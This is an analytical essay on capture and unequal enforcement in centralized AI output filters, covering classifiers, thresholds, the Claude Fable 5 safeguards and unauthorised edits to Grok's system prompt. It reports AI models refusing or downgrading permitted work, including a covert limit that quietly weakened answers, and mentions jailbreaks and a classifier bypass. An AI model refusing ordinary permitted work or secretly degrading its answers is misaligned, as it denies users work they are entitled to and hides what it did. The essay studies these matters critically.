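# Capture and Discriminatory Enforcement in Centralized AI Output Filtering

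## What centralized AI output filtering is and how it can be abused

In centralized output filtering, one organisation controls a single set of checks that determines what an AI model may produce for all the products and users that depend on it. A few companies now do this for very large numbers of people. CTV News reported OpenAI's announcement that its models reach more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, and Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) gives a similar figure for a single app. These companies have serious reasons to filter, chiefly to keep their models from helping people build weapons or break into computer systems. But whoever controls or influences the checks also controls much of what users can get an AI system to write or explain. They can shape the rules to serve their own interests, and the rules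 can restrict some people more than others who do the same thing.

### The layers of a filter

A provider (the company that develops and serves a model) shapes the model's output at several points. The earliest is before training, when the provider can remove material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that this works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. This filtering is also hard to do well on very large datasets, partly because whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. Users see only that the model doesn't know something and can't tell that the gap is deliberate.

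Refusals come from the model itself, which learns in training to decline some requests. Human raters score sample answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, so it also picks up their errors and biases. Developers also write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards, and train the model to refuse them.

System instructions, text that the provider places before the conversation and usually hides from the user, are easier to change. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced one that concerns the provider itself. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to suspend two of them for some weeks. The instruction tells Claude to confirm the suspension if a user asks, and to describe the export controls fairly without offering opinions. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic could have instructed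 Claude to evade the question by changing a few lines.

Providers also use safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and flag those in a forbidden category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything that touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then decides which threat category, if any, the answer belongs to and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers, so that a trick that beats one layer is less likely to beat the other. Some providers use a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

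The last layer depends on who the user is. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds and can restrict, suspend or ban them. It sets a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk and a looser one for organisations and professionals it has vetted. Two people can therefore send the same words to the same model and get different answers. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool because much defensive security work looks like an attack.

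This pattern is common, though not every provider documents its layers as fully. xAI's safety framework also combines safety training with classifiers on requests and answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that framework and marks it down for vagueness.

### What makes the filtering centralized

The same model may power a chatbot, a bank's customer service tool, a coding assistant and an independent developer's writing app. If the model refuses a kind of request, every product built on it may refuse too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* gives this as its reason for testing models instead of chatbots. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, accessed ten commercial models through the Google and Microsoft clouds and switched off the clouds' own content filters. The models still refused many requests, because a customer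 cannot switch off what the provider has trained into the model.

The layers differ in how widely they apply. A system instruction written for one chatbot affects only that chatbot, while a trained refusal applies wherever the model is used. Classifiers can apply nearly as widely. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a classifier update that went first to the company's own apps, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. A downstream business can add its own restrictions, but removing one imposed upstream is much harder, and the business may not know it exists.

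### Why providers filter at all

The best argument for filtering is that it can prevent severe misuse, and by late 2026 this argument was based on tests of an existing model rather than speculation about future ones. OpenAI's staff set GPT-6 Astra to attack a widely used, hardened web browser. They supervised the model but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working chain of exploits against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more it had adapted the chain to the official release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that a model with such abilities needed stronger safeguards before release, and warned that these would sometimes block legitimate work.

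Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But the same knowledge is often both dangerous and useful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work looks much the same whether it comes from a pharmacologist or from someone planning to poison people.

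No filter stops everything, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks and can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI argues that a would-be biological attacker probably needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans can help considerably by adding friction even when one answer slips through. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about how attackers work. The argument also covers only a small part of what filters do. Justifying a block on help with a pathogen does not justify blocking a protest flyer, even though a provider may use the same machinery for both.

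### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier typically scores each text for how likely it is to belong in the forbidden category, and the filter acts on any text that scores above a set threshold. A false positive is a legitimate request or answer that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. When a false negative could be catastrophic, a provider may accept many false positives, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

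SecureBio, an outside group that tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, measured both sides of the bargain. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model. Over the same step the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, so wrongful refusals rose from about 1 in 100 to nearly 5. (These were test questions about biology, where mistakes are likeliest; the rate across ordinary traffic would be far lower.)

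The trade-off holds within one filter, other things being equal, but a stricter model is not necessarily safer than a more lenient one. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.70% and gave unsafe answers to 11.70%. A provider that defends a high false-positive rate as necessary for safety should give some evidence that its filter could not do better on both measures.

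Even a good filter flags far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests (950) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest (about 500,000).

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 950 | 50 |
| 99,999,000 legitimate requests | about 500,000 | about 99.5 million |

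That makes roughly 526 wrong flags for each right one, so a request known only to have been flagged has about a 99.8% chance of being legitimate. For half of all flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 105,000.

This is the reason for checking in stages. Suppose a slower check re-reads everything flagged, keeps 95% of the right flags and clears 98% of the wrong ones. About 900 right flags and 10,000 wrong ones remain, or about 11 wrong flags for every right one. That is a huge improvement, but a single flag is still a poor basis for banning anyone. None of this proves that the filter is a bad idea. If one of the 950 requests would have led to an epidemic, preventing it may justify giving half a million people a weaker answer, but we should still ask who those people are.

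Suppose a filter screens 100 million legitimate requests, a tenth of them from one group of users, and wrongly flags that group's requests at a rate of 1%, twice the rate for everyone else. The group gets about 100,000 wrong flags, or 18% of the total, and everyone else gets about 450,000. If errors are independent, a member of the group who sends 100 legitimate requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with 39% for anyone else. The overall false-positive rate is 0.55%, up from 0.5% if everyone were flagged at the lower rate, so someone who looks only at that figure would have no reason to suspect the disparity.

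Deliberate abuse could go unnoticed in the same way. If someone had tuned the original filter to flag another 10,000 legitimate requests, all expressing one political view, the overall rate would have risen from 0.50% to 0.51%.

Error rates in real filters can differ by this much or more. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in one test, an early version of such a filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of standard chemistry questions and 26.05% of expert-level ones. Larger classifiers generally reduced the problem, which suggests that much of it came from the classifier's limited ability to handle chemistry.

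### Capture and discriminatory enforcement

Capture is the steady shift of a rule-maker or enforcer away from the public purpose it was given and towards a particular interest. Economists developed the idea for government regulators and have several theories of when it happens. With an AI filter, the rule-makers are the staff who write the forbidden categories, and the enforcers are the people who train the classifiers, set the thresholds and handle complaints. The interest might be that of a government, a large customer, a campaign group or the provider's own business. The idea fits AI companies awkwardly because no legislature gave them their purpose. The nearest substitute is the purpose a provider announces, such as preventing mass-casualty weapons, and one can ask whether the provider's rules still serve that purpose.

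Discriminatory enforcement means applying the same written rule more strictly to some groups or viewpoints than to others whose conduct is similar. A higher rate of flags in one country is therefore not a sign of discrimination if users there ask for more malware.

Either abuse can occur without the other. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 it limited the model's help with developing frontier AI models. Its stated reason, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, was concern about speeding up AI development as a whole. The limit would also hinder Anthropic's competitors. That this counted in the decision is only a suspicion, but suppose it did. The rule would then be captured by the provider's own interest, even if Anthropic enforced it identically against everyone who made such a request. (At first the limit worked without telling the user. After an outcry, Willison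 (2026) noted, Anthropic apologised and made it visible.)

Filtering can discriminate without capture. In tests by Hasan and Biswas, Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a prompt whose writer spoke of being proud to be Jewish, on the ground that its answer might seem discriminatory. It is hard to see whose interest this serves. Hasan and Biswas attribute such refusals to words naming a group, which can trigger a refusal even when the prompt has no harmful intent.

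US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deciding differently because of group membership, from disparate impact, which is a neutral rule whose burden falls unequally. The chemistry filter is a case of disparate impact because no rule singled out professional chemists, but people who ask expert questions would have borne most of the errors. The Oversight Board's results look more like disparate treatment. The Board asked models for protest flyers and satirical poems about the authorities of ten countries and territories, in otherwise identical words. The models refused 34% of the requests about places that enforce laws against criticising those in power, and 14% of the requests about places that do not.

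Unequal treatment by a trained model may be unintended, though. The Board could not determine whether the gap came from the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or some mixture, so it could not say whether any government's interest lay behind it. Asking the models does not help, because some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

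## Finding out who controls a filter

To trace a gap like the one the Oversight Board found to somebody's decision, an assessor needs to know who makes the filter and who can alter it. Six questions go a long way:

1. **Who names the forbidden categories?** This settles which subjects the filter touches at all.
2. **Who writes the definitions?** "Biology" could mean every question about cells, or only work on making pathogens more dangerous.
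3. **Who sets the threshold?** Staff can make a filter much stricter without changing a word of its rules.
4. **Who grants exemptions?** The same rule can bind a student and leave a large company free.
5. **Who sees the flags?** A user who sees only their own can't tell whether others get fewer.
6. **Who can change any of this without telling anyone?** If someone can, the first five answers may already be out of date.

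"The company decides" is a poor answer to any of these questions, because a company's safety team, sales team and owner may want different things. The assessor should ask for at least a job title, and for a record of the power being used.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has published enough about Claude Fable 5 to answer most of these questions, at least at the company level. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, and the filter is the difference between them.

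Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 named three filtered categories: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). The fourth, frontier AI development, was in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document, so someone who read only the announcement would have missed it.

Anthropic defines allowed and restricted content in a set of rules it calls the classifier's constitution. Staff write training data from these rules and train the classifier on it. Anthropic rewrote the very broad biology rules over the summer with comments from experts inside and outside the company, but its announcement doesn't include the experts' names or the rules.

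Anthropic also sets the threshold, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how. The company deliberately flags some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. The margin is sensible because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, partly to launch sooner, since a narrower filter would have taken weeks or months more to build. The false positives were thus partly a result of the early release, and many of them affected people with ordinary questions about biology.

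By the end of June the US government also had some influence on the cybersecurity classifier. Amazon researchers had found a way around it, the government had imposed export controls, and Anthropic worked with officials to train a replacement. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. If that is right, programmers got more false positives with little direct gain in safety. The blogger rentierdigital describes a test from the day after Fable 5 returned, in which the filter sent 9 of 12 debugging tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's warning of more false positives.

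When a request is flagged, users of Anthropic's apps see a notice if another model answers. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal labeled with a category, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic sees far more. At launch it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and promised to log every time a person accessed it. It later announced a system that lets businesses hold the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Even with that system, no customer can compare its own flags with everyone else's, which a test for discrimination requires.

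### How often the classifiers fire

Reports differ on how often the safeguards triggered at launch. Some give under 5% of sessions and others 0.05% of queries. Only the session figure, which is an average, comes from Anthropic's announcement. The two figures could be compatible, because a session can contain many requests, especially when Claude is working through a long coding task. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session of 100 requests would have about a 4.9% chance of at least one.

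A novelist can learn roughly what to expect from averages of this kind, but a virologist can learn almost nothing from them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, collects counts from independent evaluators that vary enormously with the subject. Anthropic's system card adds a count from the company's own tests.

| Where the count comes from | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 | Unit |
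|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early use | under 5% | sessions |
| Artificial Analysis, index of ten tests | about 8% | tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | questions |
| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 20.9% | trials |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | about 35% | tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity | nearly 100% | questions |

Benchmarks contain far more hard science and hacking than ordinary conversation does, so the higher figures don't refute Anthropic's, but they give some idea of what specialists faced. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

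Scientists complained at once. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported a bug in which Fable 5 switched models on the first turn of nearly every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* is the source for this account, and it is not a strong one. If the account is accurate, the greeting is very unlikely to have triggered the switch, and the cause may have been stored memory or something else he hadn't typed.

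On 7 August Anthropic announced that its retrained biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published with the next version, applied the same 85% only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements can be true if most of the old fallbacks were requests of that kind. A patient with lab results to interpret gained a lot, but a virologist may have gained nothing, because virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model. Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research. If the cut mainly affected everyday questions, professionals now account for a larger share of the remaining flags.

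A fall in flags can also come from a new definition of what to flag rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, and said that part of the drop came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked. That may well be an improvement, but it changes the answer to question two, and this part of the drop is not evidence of better accuracy. Customers had some part in these changes. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

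### Safety limits that also protect the provider

Two of the four categories protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. The safety argument for blocking distillation is that a copy can have most of Claude's abilities and none of its safeguards. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to train competing models this way, and that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. The commercial argument is as easy to make, since a distilled copy competes with Claude at a fraction of what Claude cost to develop. I don't think the details of the filter can show which reason is behind it, because a company would block requests for Claude's verbatim reasoning in either case.

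According to its help page, Anthropic charges for requests flagged for biology, distillation or frontier AI development even when it refuses them before producing any output. Anthropic says it does this to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. A customer can therefore be charged for a refusal when the classifier wrongly flags a request, and has to rely on Anthropic's claim that this is rare.

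The limit on frontier AI development is harder to judge. It covers work such as building the infrastructure to train large models and designing specialised chips. The concern behind it predates the product, which supports the safety reading. The Anthropic system card quotes a February 2026 risk report in which the company feared speeding up other developers whose systems would be as dangerous as its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The limit is also narrow. Anthropic first estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and did not apply one to the less capable Opus 5.

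Anthropic's terms of service, however, already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The system card presents the classifiers as a way to enforce that ban and calls them "our competitive use safeguards" in a heading. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the claim that companies use AI safety as a cover for monopoly. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledged that the motive might be partly competitive but considered it legitimate.

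Howard's objection is strong against the idea that the limit slows AI development as a whole, because the leading developer at the time had exempted itself. It is weaker against the narrower worry about developers with poor safeguards. But that worry would justify admitting a rival whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's, and Anthropic describes a classifier that looks for topics, with no mention of the customer's safety record. The company has verification programmes for security and life sciences, but its help pages describe none for AI development. If it admitted rivals that had passed an outside safety review, the safety explanation would be much easier to believe. Until then, the most likely explanation is that the company is acting on both safety concerns and its own interests, and that nobody outside it checks the balance between them.

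### The safeguard that users could not see

While the limit on AI development work was still hidden, Fable 5 answered requests for such work, but less well. Requests in the other three categories caused a visible switch to Opus 4.8. According to the original wording, which Mowshowitz preserved in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included modifying the prompt, steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) and light retraining. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model was incapable, the question was bad or Anthropic had intervened.

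Anthropic's defence of the secrecy had some merit. In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. It could aim an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. But users who don't know about a flag can't report it as a mistake, so only Anthropic could have counted the false positives.

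The critics included some of Anthropic's usual allies in AI safety. The day after launch, the company called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the category, but flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 like the rest, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic then replaced the passage in the system card. A changelog records the replacement, but the old text is available only from people who copied it, so assessors should save dated copies of everything they cite.

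The answer to the sixth question is that Anthropic can change the filter without telling users, and it ran part of the filter that way for about a day. It disclosed the practice in one paragraph of a very long document. Outsiders found that paragraph within hours, but without it they might never have known about the practice.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Individuals turned out to be able to change the output of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the system instructions without approval, as Engadget recalled in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

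At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the instructions again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of its policies, and acknowledged that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of such changes. xAI did not disclose who made the change, as Neowin noted in *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

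The February change protected the owner's reputation, and the May change concerned the country where he grew up. These connections are a reason to ask whether he was involved, but they are not evidence that he ordered either change. An employee may have acted on personal conviction or guessed at what would please him. It is more useful for an assessor to know that twice in four months, someone could change the same layer of the system without approval. A system instruction can be rewritten in minutes, while retraining a classifier takes new rules, new data and a lot of testing, which many people are likely to notice.

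xAI responded by adding checks on employees, setting up a round-the-clock monitoring team and publishing Grok's system instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. That put it ahead of most competitors. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* names only xAI and Anthropic among the major companies it checked as making theirs public. Publication helps, but it covers a single layer, and readers have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Someone who can evade review might also leave the public copy alone.

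An assessor has to test a model's instructions as well as read them, because even an accurate copy doesn't show what the model will do. In July 2025, two months after xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts, and that the recent changes seemed to have encouraged toxic output.

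### Who gets an exemption

Exempting vetted users spares the specialists who suffer most from false positives without loosening the filter for everyone.

Mythos 5 was the first such exemption from the Fable 5 classifiers. Anthropic worked with the US government to give it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By October 2026 the company had a more formal scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

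| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Certifications, accreditation, test reports or similar |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and why the lower tier is not enough |

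Most of this seems reasonable given the danger involved. The lowest tier is open to independent researchers, with a target of two days for a decision. Still, the conditions favour established organisations. Individuals need a paid plan and government-issued photo identification, and they can't apply for the higher tiers, however skilled they are. A small testing firm with neither an accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a vulnerability must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government. It can also narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

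An organisation's nationality also affects its access, at least for now. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. A hospital defending its network in Nairobi has the same need as one in Ohio. There may be good security reasons to start with organisations that the government can check easily, but an assessor should find out how long the restriction will last.

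In biology, access goes mostly to institutions. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, also developed with the US government, serves organisations that do research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, so an institution must be the right kind of customer to be trusted. Before admitting an institution, OpenAI reviews its biosafety and security controls, among other things.

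Exemptions may also weaken the pressure to improve the filter. Large laboratories and security firms are best able to show that a classifier is wrong, and they have less reason to complain about other users' restrictions once they are exempt. This is a guess about incentives, but an assessor can test it by checking whether false positives among unvetted users keep falling after the exemptions begin.

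*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes taking part of the decision away from the provider. Research institutions would vouch for their members and take responsibility for vetting them, much as banks must verify who their customers are. Automated checks would screen the biological sequences a model produces and look for activity that doesn't fit a user's declared research. A university probably knows its virologists better than an AI company does, and a provider with a grudge or a commercial motive would find it harder to exclude one of them. Scientists without an institution would still need another way to get access, and someone would have to decide which institutions could vouch for people.

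## Judging the risk of capture

Once an assessor knows who controls a filter, it makes sense to ask who would gain from influencing those people, and how much. Economists have asked this about government regulators for more than fifty years. Their theory is good for identifying which parts of a filter an interested party would target, but much weaker as proof that one has succeeded.

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

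In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, industries get regulation from political parties in exchange for votes and money. Many economists had previously assumed that regulation existed to protect the public and that its bad results were mistakes.

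The public lets this happen because each person loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile. Suppose a rule brings one company $10 million and costs 20 million people $1 each. The public loses twice what the company gains, but the company can sensibly spend millions to get the rule, while nobody else has a reason to spend more than a dollar to stop it. Most people won't learn that the rule exists, because finding out would take more than a dollar's worth of their time.

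An industry with political power usually wants control over entry rather than a cash subsidy, because new firms would soon arrive to share the subsidy. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's most useful example for a filter designer is the limits on truck loads. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more. The difference makes little sense as a way to protect roads, since both trucks wear them out, but only a truck that runs between stations competes with the railway. An assessor can check a filter for similar distinctions between what it allows and what it blocks, where somebody's business interests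 explain the distinction much better than the stated danger does.

Stigler also compared truck weight limits across the states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Honest regulators would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the results are consistent with a mixture of motives.

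Sam Peltzman extended the theory of capture in 1976 to officials who need support from several sides. Raising a regulated price pleases producers and annoys consumers, so the official stops when a further rise would lose as much support as it gained. The price ends up between the competitive level and the one a monopolist would choose. A captured filter may therefore sometimes hurt the interest that influences it, and an assessor shouldn't take one such case as proof of independence.

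Rules with real benefits can also favour big firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts Peltzman's later example of US drug approval, whose costs large companies can bear far more easily than small innovators. AI companies probably create a similar effect when they ask security firms for certifications and accreditations before exempting them from filtering.

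In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named the alliances behind many such rules "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they closed the legal competition for a day. The Baptists made the public argument, which let politicians help the bootleggers while appearing to act on principle. People have applied the idea to almost every regulatory alliance in the United States, but nobody has tested it systematically, so it is more useful for raising questions about a rule than as an established finding.

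The Baptist can be right about a rule that the bootlegger also supports, but the bootlegger's support is a reason to look for another rule that would serve the Baptist as well and the bootlegger less. For example, a tax on Sunday sales might have reduced drinking just as much without shifting the trade to bootleggers. Similarly, exempting safety-reviewed rivals from Anthropic's limit on AI development would serve safety as well while giving Anthropic less protection from competition.

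### When an enforcer would hide evidence

Stigler says little about the official who does the favour. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper whose final version appeared in a journal in 1991, models that official's choice. The model has a firm, an agency that investigates it, and a Congress that relies on the agency's reports.

1. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and the firm knows which. Congress sees the firm's costs but not how hard its managers worked to keep them down.
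2. An efficient firm that passes for an inefficient one can reach the expected costs with less effort. Call the value of this to the firm D, its stake.
3. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's type. It can hide the proof but cannot forge it.
4. An inefficient firm makes no surplus whether or not Congress learns the truth, so it won't pay to hide anything. An efficient firm would lose D, so it will.
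5. Getting a dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm more than a dollar, say 1 + λ dollars. Bribes can lead to prosecution, and an official would rather have the money than an expensive dinner. The agency can therefore receive at most kD, where k = 1/(1 + λ).
6. Congress pays the agency an extra amount, s, when it brings proof. The agency reports honestly if s is at least kD.

Laffont and Tirole count the risk of punishment as part of λ. A filter's designer will want to see it separately, because detection and penalties are things a designer can change. Let p be the chance that somebody discovers the favour, let P be the penalty, and let k cover only the other losses. This is a small extension of their condition. An enforcer who cares only about the expected payoff hides the evidence when

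kD > s + pP

With a stake of $10 million and a k of 0.3, the favour is worth $3 million to the enforcer, so s + pP must be at least $3 million. If honesty earns the enforcer $500,000, the expected penalty must be at least $2.5 million. The fine needed to reach that amount depends heavily on the remaining terms.

| Situation | Value of the favour to the enforcer | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stake $10 million, k = 0.3, 10% chance of detection | $3 million | $25 million |
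| Chance of detection rises to 50% | $3 million | $5 million |
| Favours become harder to pass on (k = 0.1) | $1 million | $5 million |
| Stake falls to $2 million | $0.6 million | $1 million |

Few employees could pay a $25 million fine, so a threat of punishment would not be credible in the starting case. Cutting the stake to a fifth helps more than making detection five times as likely, because the reward for honesty then offsets most of the smaller gain from dishonesty.

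In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress also responds by reducing the stake. It gives inefficient firms weaker incentives to cut costs, so an efficient firm has less to gain by imitating one. No bribe changes hands in their solution, but the possibility of one still raises costs and prices for the public. The designer of a filter could reduce stakes by keeping categories narrow, or by using a fallback wherever an outright block isn't necessary, but either measure could let through something harmful.

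Groups with opposing interests can both push an agency to hide information. In a second version of the model, local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution can also influence the agency. They want the firm to produce less, and a poorly informed Congress orders less from an inefficient firm, so they too can gain when the agency hides what it knows. Laffont and Tirole call the firm and the residents "objective accomplices". Consumers who want more output gain nothing from Congress's ignorance and have no influence in the model, even if they are well organised.

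Something similar could happen with a filter. A provider that fears bad publicity and a campaign group that wants a subject suppressed may both prefer that nobody publishes figures on false positives. Wrongly blocked users need those figures published, so an enforcer whose power lies in withholding them has nothing to offer these users.

### Influence without a bribe

Outright bribes are probably rare. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a firm may do better to offer regulators well-paid jobs later than to bribe them. Because hiring is public, current regulators can see that the firm rewards leniency, which they couldn't learn from a hidden payment. The staff who run AI filters can move to other AI companies, large customers or government, and an assessor should ask whether any of these potential employers had a stake in their decisions.

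An enforcer may also help a special interest without realising it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. In information capture, an industry selects the facts that officials see, sets the terms of the discussion or buries officials in material that supports its view. In cultural capture, officials side with people they identify with, know socially or look up to.

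The people who write a filter's cybersecurity rules probably hear a lot from large security firms, which have data on attacks and staff to present it. They are less likely to hear from a student whose homework the filter blocked. Everyone involved may be honest, in which case higher penalties would achieve nothing. Consulting people harmed by false positives, and publishing a list of everyone consulted, would help more.

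*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation is especially prone to capture where technology changes fast, the industry knows much more than its regulators, and resources are concentrated. All three conditions apply to government regulation of AI. A provider's own filter team can get technical information more easily than a regulator can, but its members work for the same company as the people whose products they restrict, and often share their worldview.

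### Who gains from a blocked category, and who would notice

The theory suggests going through a filter category by category. The gains in the table below are what someone could get from a block, whether or not they asked for one.

| Blocked category | Who could gain, apart from the public | Who bears the cost | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on pathogens | Laboratories with exemptions | Biologists without an institution | Specialists, quickly |
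| Software exploits | Security firms with exemptions, makers of flawed software | Small testing firms, independent researchers | Specialists, quickly |
| Building frontier AI | The provider | Rival developers, academics | Rivals, if the block is visible |
| Song lyrics and long quotations | Publishers | Teachers, fans, parodists | Many people, each losing little |
| Mockery of a named ruler | The ruler | Satirists, dissidents | Hardly anyone who doesn't try other names |

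By Stigler's reasoning, the bottom two rows deserve more suspicion than they usually get. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocked too much, it affected scientists who had a professional interest in complaining, and Anthropic announced a narrower version within two months. But someone who can't get a satirical poem about a ruler will probably move on without complaining. The uneven refusals came to light only through the Oversight Board's identically worded requests.

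The provider writes these rules, enforces them and runs a business that they affect. If an outside company tries to influence a member of the filter team, Laffont and Tirole's model still fits fairly well. Management takes the place of Congress and can reward honesty and punish favours.

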